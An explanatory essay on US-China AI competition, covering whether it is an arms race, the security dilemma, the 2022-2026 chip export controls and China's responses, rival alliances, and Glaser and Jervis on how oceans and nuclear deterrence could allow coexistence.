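# Can the United States and China avoid an AI arms race, and what would reduce it?

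## What an AI arms race is and where the two countries stand

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. Their companies compete to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their armed forces are putting AI into drones, targeting and command, and both states want secure supplies of the chips that AI needs. American officials often call this competition an "AI arms race".

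In the strict sense, an arms race is a competition in which two rivals each build up military power mainly in response to the other's build-up. Britain and Germany had one in warships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union had one in nuclear weapons. Commercial and scientific rivals can spend just as heavily, but for reasons other than protection from each other. A carmaker outspends its competitor on engines to win customers, and a laboratory hurries towards a discovery to get the credit.

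Calling the competition between the two countries a race affects policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers use the race with China as a central argument for light regulation at home. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and judged the risks of moving too slowly greater than those of imperfectly aligned AI.

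### The objection that AI is not a weapon

The defence analyst Paul Scharre made the fullest case against the label "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. A country that electrifies its factories early grows richer, and eventually stronger, without arming against anyone.

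Scharre also applied a numerical test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term "arms race" for countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 to 25. Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and entanglement, but not the one on spending. An outside estimate for fiscal year 2020 put American military research on AI at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes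 to the military whose organisation can absorb the technology.

AI's share of the budget in 2020 was too small to drive up total military spending, which is what Wallace's test measures, but that share doesn't show how fast AI spending itself was growing.

Other critics question what "winning" would mean. Machine learning is a set of tools for tasks ranging from recognising objects to composing music, as Pascal and Hwang noted in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019). CEPA, a think tank, argues that the leading companies pursue profit, do not build weapons, and measure success in revenue and market share.

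These objections count against calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, but they don't rule out an arms race in part of it. Steel and steam turbines had many civilian uses, and Britain and Germany still built rival battle fleets with them. Most scholars seem to accept this distinction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement that the overall competition is not an arms race, and agreement that it could contain one in military applications.

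### Three contests

The contest over frontier models is mainly commercial. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The American companies would have reason to race each other even if they had no Chinese competitor. The character of the contest could change if a government became convinced that the first state to reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human experts in nearly every intellectual task) could overpower every rival. That government would then have reason to treat the model itself as a weapon. A US congressional commission came close to this in 2024, when it recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

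The contest over chips is about compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. The United States restricts which chips China can buy, and China is trying to make its own, so this contest looks more like an embargo than an arms race. Compute also limits the other two contests. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that people in the American debate lump frontier capability together with talent, electricity, data and the spread of AI through the economy, then count a Chinese strength in any of them as a sign that China is catching up. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

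Military uses of AI fit the definition best, and the American figures have changed greatly since Scharre wrote. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The total defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Pentagon separately requested $29.5 billion for military AI supercomputing, according to Edwards's *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (2026). Together, the two items make up between 5 and 6 per cent of the total. That share is not directly comparable with the old 0.7 per cent, because the autonomous warfare request also covers drone platforms and logistics.

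These sums are all requests. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the base budget, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the wider request depends on reconciliation, a special legislative procedure. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, recommended about $1.07 trillion for the programmes its bill covers. It called this the largest annual discretionary sum for defence in American history in real terms, but put the defence budget at 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

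Wallace's condition about causes is harder to meet. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that the department's policy on autonomous weapons needed updating because of adversaries' new capabilities and lessons from fighting Iran. His examples were an interceptor for Chinese hypersonic missiles and autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of an emerging arms race and cited Chinese investment of more than $300 billion, but according to IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul*, that figure covers energy and computing infrastructure, which serves civilian as well as military ends. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes reciprocal competition from two militaries that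 happen to modernise in parallel. If Congress granted the full request, American spending would pass Wallace's threshold for growth. Evidence that each side is arming mainly because of the other is thinner, so the facts support little more than calling this a "possible arms race in military AI".

### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even though neither wants to attack.

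Suppose states A and B have missiles that can reach each other and no wish to use them. A installs an AI system that detects and shoots down incoming missiles within seconds, and intends it only for defense. B's generals notice that the system would also let A strike first and then weaken B's retaliation, so they automate their own forces to fire sooner. A now faces a faster opponent and automates further. Both states have spent money and have less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

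Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can still arm if they don't trust each other enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state values mutual restraint at 3, arming while the other holds back at 2, mutual arming at 1, and holding back while the other arms at 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds one half. If being the only unarmed state is worse, at −2 instead of 0, *p* must exceed three quarters, so a state that is more afraid of falling behind needs more trust before it will hold back.

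That trust is hard to establish with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that planes and missiles can be counted from a distance, whereas AI is hard to count and assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Much also depends on the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack and conquer compared with how easy it is to defend. When defence is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbour. It is unclear which side AI favours. Cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured assaults, but some analysts expect AI to help attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons.

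Arming is not always a mistake. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure may deter it. The harm comes from the rival's response, but a state is sometimes better off arming even when it expects one.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for new weapons in peacetime (arms race stability).

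Crisis stability concerns the hours or days of a confrontation. It is high when each side can safely wait, and low when each believes that whoever fires first will end up much better off. Arms-race stability concerns the years between confrontations. It is high when a new weapon would give its owner little advantage, so the rival does not need to hurry to match it.

Nuclear powers get much of both kinds of stability from second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Submarines and mobile launchers provide it because an attacker cannot find them all. If both sides have such forces, striking first would be ruinous, and a few hundred extra warheads make no important difference. But a state can have one kind of stability without the other. A state that trusts its submarines today has no reason to strike first in a crisis, but it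 may still race if it expects a rival's technology to expose those submarines in five years.

That expectation is the main link between frontier AI and nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could locate hidden launchers or make missile defence impenetrable, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Rendall and his co-authors add that fear of a first strike, even if groundless, could make states quick to launch their own weapons. Much less advanced military AI also affects crisis stability, because it shortens the time leaders have to decide and to talk. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether the greatest dangers lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

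### The position in late 2026

American companies have the leading models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports late-November scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro does lead among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run.

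The United States and its partners also have better chips and more of them. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT offers 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) at low precision, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 offers 50 for inference (running finished models). Much of China's compute has come from American technology by indirect routes. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in Hindustan Times, cites an estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The same article reports a forecast by the bank UBS that domestic firms could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, although the Chinese foundry SMIC still cannot make the most advanced kinds.

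The Trump administration's goal is that the United States "continues to dominate globally", according to a June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the American analyst Kyle Chan said that China wants AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government, and cares much less than American laboratories about reaching AGI. His fellow guest David Edelman agreed that "race" oversimplifies, but thought the idea was more deeply built into policy in China than in the United States. VOA reported that both governments see a shared danger in AI that escapes control and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents.

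On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new terms the same legal meaning as the old one, so a federal document about "super intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot. The single word "superintelligence" keeps the researchers' meaning, a level of ability that Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, judged today's models to be nowhere near.

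Four views of the rivalry lead to different policies:

- Two nuclear powers with an ocean between them can leave each other alone, because neither could conquer the other at a bearable cost, whoever has the better AI.
- The United States must reach the most powerful AI first and stay ahead, because a large enough lead would let its holder overpower every rival.
- Racing defeats its own purpose, because it makes war and the loss of human control over AI more likely for both countries, including the one in front.
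- China is not racing to superintelligence and is concentrating on putting AI to use across its economy, so the United States has less reason to hurry than its leaders suppose.

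## What pushes the two countries to race

The United States and China could end up in an arms race even if neither government wants one. Both have reasons to hurry: fear of the other side's weapons, competition among companies, secrecy, domestic politics, and the belief that the first country to build the most powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage. Most of these pressures contributed to American controls on chip exports, and China's response to the controls has added to them.

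### Fear of the other side's forces

The security dilemma is worse when commanders can't tell how well the other side's new AI systems work, because to be safe, they will assume the systems work well.

American plans give Chinese commanders plenty of reason to be cautious. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched a strategy to create "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force" (*War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*). The department says the strategy's projects include drone swarms, software agents that help manage a battle, and ways to turn intelligence into weapons faster (*Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*).

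On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) described an interim effort, Project Agincourt, in which soldiers, engineers and companies will test such systems in exercises and, where possible, in combat. The Pentagon hopes to launch the command by October 2027 but first needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026).

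Hegseth cited the lessons of the war in Ukraine and a purchasing system too slow for the battlefield. Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in that war, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China may not have been the main motive, but Chinese planners still have to prepare for the result.

The Chinese army also wants AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power described a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI and large data sets help commanders quickly find weak points in American forces and direct strikes at them. This is an American account of Chinese intentions, and it describes a concept rather than a working system. But American commanders who expect faster Chinese decisions have a reason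 to speed up their own.

The same fear shaped export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave Chinese military modernisation as its reason for the chip rules of October 2022, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. The technology analyst Paul Triolo disputed the military link in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, arguing that the companies behind China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out military use, because any army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help.

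### Belief in a first-mover prize

If a government believes that the first country to reach AGI will hold a lasting advantage, it will see coming second as permanent defeat. Whether or not that belief is true, the government will spend more, accept more risk and try to hold its rival back, and the rival will notice.

Triolo thinks this belief guides American officials, and he treats the April 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 chip as a major step in the effort to hold China back. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. The chip is suited to inference, which officials saw as the way to get from chatbots to reasoning systems and then to agents that act on a user's behalf, so they regarded the chip as the last hardware chokepoint. The administration reversed the ban within months, so the belief evidently competes with other aims, including sales.

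The danger may be greatest when one country seems close to AGI but nobody can be sure. Triolo suggests that either government might then consider cyber or physical attacks on the other's data centres. He also worries about Taiwan, where the foundry TSMC makes the most advanced American-designed chips. If Beijing thought those chips were about to give American companies AGI, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have. Both scenarios are conjectures about how leaders would behave.

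### Competition among companies

Laboratories in China, like those in the United States, have commercial reasons to hurry. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese laboratories compete with each other to survive far more than they cooperate against the United States. MiniMax earns roughly 70 per cent of its revenue abroad. Alibaba released its models openly to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. Graylin acknowledges that the Chinese state can still direct these companies when it thinks an important national interest is at stake.

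Competition between companies becomes national rivalry when their governments are rivals. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in late 2024 and early 2025, showed that a Chinese company could build advanced models despite US export controls. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to keep strict controls on chip exports to China. In May its co-founder Jack Clark said DeepSeek was over-hyped but might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute.

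Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By late 2024 he was calling for limits on access to chips and chipmaking equipment so that democracies would stay ahead of autocracies. The Cairo Review presents this as a reversal, though it could also be a consistent response to a race that Amodei thought had already begun. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the limits it supports on security grounds, while Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has a commercial interest in opposing them.

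### Secrecy and worst-case estimates

A government that can't see its rival's best AI work has to guess how advanced it is. An official who underestimates a threat usually gets more blame than one who overestimates it, so the guesses lean towards the worst plausible case. According to Graylin, both governments knew little about DeepSeek's advances before the company became famous in January 2025. A surprise like that makes officials more likely to believe the next alarming estimate.

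Experts disagree about the gap between the best American and Chinese models, even when they compare models that anyone can test. In the spring of 2026, Graylin put the gap at two to three months, while ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months later that year. An American official who fears being overtaken has reason to plan around the lower estimate, and a Chinese official may suspect that American laboratories are holding back better models than the ones they sell.

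American AI companies are more secretive than Chinese ones. Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their models, and many let users download the models. The leading American companies keep their models closed, and Triolo expects them to withhold their most advanced capabilities from the public altogether. Even allied governments would then struggle to tell how close anyone was to AGI.

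### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies often oppose rules for AI by pointing to China. If people accept that any American delay benefits China, supporters of a safety rule have to answer a national-security objection as well as the usual complaints about cost. Companies then face fewer limits, and Chinese officials have less reason to expect American restraint.

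Industry used a version of the argument even against a rule aimed at China. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. Jason Oxman, the head of a technology trade group, complained that it was written with too little regard for American competitiveness and asked the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it. Nvidia claimed the rule would do nothing for American security, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. In May, just before the compliance deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though probably not only because of industry pressure.

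Graylin rejects the claim that the United States can't regulate because China won't slow down. He points out that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world and that its government reviews models before public release. This shows that Beijing will accept some delay for the sake of control, but much of the regulation concerns content, so it isn't good evidence that safety rules for frontier models wouldn't put American companies at a disadvantage.

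### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Since then, companies have looked for chips, middlemen and locations that the rules did not cover, and BIS has extended the rules to cover them.

In October 2023 BIS began judging chips by performance density, roughly their computing power per unit of area, rather than by the speed of the connections between them. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to the law firm Kelley Drye.

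Renting chips was harder to control, because a Chinese company that could not import the best Nvidia chips could still pay to use them in someone else's data centre. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed a lot of it to Chinese companies. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule that May, it did not ban training models abroad for Chinese companies, but it warned that the practice could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

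On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on renting chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, at roughly 16,000 units each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

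The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days from the effective date, which BIS expected to be 19 November, to obtain a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and meets the reporting requirements. The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

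The rule may be open to a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government.

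Domestic politics also affected the decision. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the rule through, according to American reporting cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The rule also came out days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, when American politicians had little to gain from defending chip sales to China.

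### How China has responded

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out and complained that Washington had departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China also has leverage through minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

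By May 2025 China had responded to American chip controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and The Cairo Review predicted production stoppages at electric vehicle makers. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs that spring, so the chip controls were not the only cause of the bans. The bans give the United States a reason to find other suppliers, just as the chip controls did for China.

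China has also limited its own purchases of American chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. According to Graylin, remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Nvidia had sold none there as of spring 2026. The Chinese government has also pressed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. In July Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system for training large models. It links many chips, which partly makes up for the weakness of each one.

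### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-sufficiency?

In December 2024 BIS claimed that its controls had hindered China's ability to produce advanced chips and AI. BIS was assessing its own policy, so its claim is weak evidence, but the behaviour of Chinese companies supports it. According to the estimate in Hindustan Times, smuggling and remote access supplied more than two fifths of China's compute, and companies have little reason to smuggle what they can easily buy at home. Graylin, a critic of the controls, accepts that the limits on chipmaking equipment have held back Huawei and the foundry SMIC in the near term. He puts Chinese alternatives one to two generations behind the most advanced Western products.

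Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they would have struggled to win. A laboratory that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to choose a weaker domestic chip. If it can't, it buys from Huawei, helps fix Huawei's software, and provides revenue for its next design. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it wants the market back, but the mechanism is plausible.

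Graylin adds that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the controls were tightening. This is weak evidence, because ChinaTalk later estimated a gap more than twice as large, and the gap might have shrunk faster without the controls. Graylin and Triolo have also written on the subject together, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent critics would.

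Both arguments can be right because they concern different periods. The controls probably slow Chinese AI now and reduce American leverage later. The November rule is likely to strengthen both effects, since it applies to companies that were renting American chips instead of buying Chinese ones. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that lifting the controls would no longer bring back all the Chinese customers.

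### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Worried about dependence, each country has also organised its partners. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing that AI needs. Its members include Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the European Union, and The Standard counts 26 signatories. The State Department presented it as a way to reduce "coercive dependencies", not to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, was more combative at the Hudson Institute, describing it as part of the effort to win the AI race.

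On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together and to set up working groups on issues such as supply chains and AI security, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories did not name China but referred to "hostile actors", Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings". Pax Silica is a political declaration and is not legally binding.

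China's grouping has a firmer legal form. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty. Membership has since grown to 37. WAICO aims to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep the technology beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). These aims are general and set no limits on particular models or weapons. The United States has not joined (Silva, 2026, *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*).

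The Standard compares the two groupings to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but gives good reasons to doubt the comparison. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Singapore wants its systems to work with both American and Chinese AI. Countries that depend on both powers have good reason to avoid choosing between them. The November chip rule also cut across the groupings. A day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS put it on the list of countries that need licences, along with WAICO members Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil.

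### Which pressures governments could change

Washington can narrow its chip rules or use them to bargain, and Beijing can do the same with its mineral rules. Congress can reject or delay the Autonomous Warfare Command. Both militaries could explain how they use AI in decisions to fire, so that each has fewer worst cases to plan for. Governments can also reduce some of the secrecy around commercial models. Bessent said in November that the two sides would discuss warnings about safety problems and ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA.

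Governments have less power over competition among companies. A government can hold all the laboratories in its own country to the same safety rules, so that careful ones don't lose customers to domestic rivals. But it can't impose those rules on laboratories in the other country without that government's cooperation, and it can't remove the profit in having the best model.

Some pressures would remain under any policy. The same model may help a bank write software and an army plan an air strike, so neither government can keep AI purely civilian. Neither can prove what it will do with its systems in ten years. A law also can't stop officials from believing that the first country to develop more advanced AI will gain a major advantage. That belief would weaken if rivals kept matching new models within months, or if leaders concluded that their nuclear weapons would protect them whoever came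 first.

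## The argument that an ocean and nuclear weapons let them coexist

In 2011 the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that China could become a superpower without a major war against the United States, because an ocean and nuclear weapons would keep both countries safe. His reasoning had four steps:

1. The Pacific makes a large conventional attack on either homeland nearly impossible. An invader would have to move an army and its supplies across thousands of miles of water to a defended coast.
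2. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike deter the attacks that the ocean doesn't prevent. The United States could keep such forces even if China became much more powerful.
3. China has the same advantages. It is rich enough to build a nuclear force that can retaliate, and most American troops and supplies are on the other side of the Pacific.
4. Each country can therefore protect itself without weakening the other, and neither has to treat the other's growth as a threat to its survival.

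Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, are usually more pessimistic about coexistence. Glaser, in *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*, calls it "a grave mistake" to consider power alone, because a state's safety also depends on how hard it is to attack and on what it knows about its rival's motives. A poorer state protected by an ocean and a capable nuclear force can hold off a richer one, so the size of China's economy is a poor guide to whether China could conquer the United States.

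China's ability to retaliate was the least certain part of the argument. In 2015 Glaser acknowledged that experts still disagreed about whether China could retaliate massively after an American first strike, but he expected its growing nuclear force to end the disagreement. He had already urged Washington not to respond with weapons designed to destroy that force, because they would signal hostility and the United States didn't need them to deter an attack on itself.

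The argument also depends on leaders knowing how safe they are. Glaser thinks that Germany before 1914 overestimated how easy invasion was, concluded that Russia's growth threatened its survival, and launched an unnecessary preventive war. He also thinks that three big arms races were mistakes that left the countries responsible less secure: Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s, and the American build-up of multiple-warhead missiles from the 1970s.

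### Jervis's theory of attack and defence

Much of this theory comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wanted to know why states aren't always at war even though no world government rules them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he explained this with two variables.

The first is the offence-defence balance, which affects crisis stability as well as arms races. Suppose that one dollar of defence offsets two dollars of offence. If state A spends $10 billion on forces that could attack, state B can restore its safety for $5 billion. If A finds B's new forces just as threatening, it can respond for $2.5 billion, and the responses keep shrinking until total spending levels off at about $20 billion. If a dollar of defence offsets only fifty cents of offence, each response is double the last, rising to $20 billion, $40 billion and then $80 billion.

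The second variable is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A state can build a line of forts without frightening its neighbours, because forts can't occupy their territory. If it buys heavy mobile artillery to break through forts, its neighbours have warning that it may attack.

Together the two variables produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
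|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises easily become wars | A milder security dilemma: states that want only safety can often all have it |
| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable: a peaceful state has no reason to buy offensive forces |

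Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to a world in which defence is easier than attack but offensive and defensive forces look alike. European leaders before 1914 believed they were in the doubly dangerous world, where attack is easier and the forces still look alike. They expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. States can therefore start an arms race because they wrongly believe that weapons favour the attacker.

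Geography helps determine whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. Oceans, large rivers and mountains slow an attacker and leave it exposed while it crosses, and the defender can concentrate all its forces on the far side. Buffer zones have a similar effect. In 1903 Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, valued Afghanistan because it had few roads and no railways, which kept Russia from using its larger army against British India. Jervis thought that if all states were self-sufficient islands, the lack of a world government would be much less of a problem, and that the United States had come close to this for most of its history.

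In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that oceans limit how far a great power can conquer, which he calls "the stopping power of water." He thinks armies decide wars between great powers, and that an army is weakest when it has to land from the sea on territory that another great power defends. No state can therefore expect to conquer the world, and the most it can hope for is to dominate its own region.

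The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a state much as a strong defence would, although nobody can reliably stop the missiles. Jervis estimated that the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national output on deterring a direct attack. If a rival spends heavily on the ability to strike first, a state can cancel the advantage by spending much less to protect its own missiles, so it has no purely military reason to match every increase.

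### What the argument would mean for AI

Applying this argument to AI is an inference. Jervis wrote in 1978, and Glaser's *Articles, Essays, & Columns* lists papers on nuclear forces, cyberwar and oil, but no title that mentions AI. The inference is that a country need not match its rival's lead in AI if that lead would not let the rival invade it or escape nuclear retaliation. The United States could then fall behind China, or China could stay behind the United States, without risking conquest.

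Jervis describes a close precedent in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The supporters won, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955, so it survived being behind for about three years. Its survival slightly supports the opponents' view, but it already had atomic bombs and was working hard to catch up.

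A margin of safety also reduces the trust that restraint requires. In the invented example of states A and B, holding back while the other side armed was worth 0, so restraint was the better choice only if the other side was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. If holding back alone is worth *c* instead, the threshold is (1 − *c*)/(2 − *c*). If an ocean and a fleet of missile submarines raise *c* to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. If they raise it to 1, so that holding back alone is no worse than a mutual build-up, any chance of cooperation makes restraint worthwhile. Jervis adds that a state in this position can wait to see what its rival builds and then respond, instead of having to guess what the rival will do.

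Waiting is safe only if a country can still respond in time. The argument would fail if AI let one country cripple the other by cyberattack across the ocean, or find and destroy the other's retaliatory forces. Even if neither happens, AI makes it hard to tell defensive systems from offensive ones, which is Jervis's second variable, because the same model can help an army plan its defences or an invasion. The best the two countries could expect is a world in which defence is easier than attack but still hard to distinguish from it. Jervis thought peaceful states could usually manage in that world if they didn't demand too much safety.

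Prestige is another reason to match a rival. Jervis considered the objection that allies and neutral countries might see a smaller arsenal as a sign of weakness, even if more missiles would have no military use. He replied that foreigners got their ideas about the nuclear balance largely from the American debate. If most American spokesmen said that a secure ability to retaliate was enough, few foreigners would judge the country by the size of its stockpile. Similarly, an American official who says that the leader in AI will dominate the world may give allies a reason to judge American power by whether the country leads in AI.

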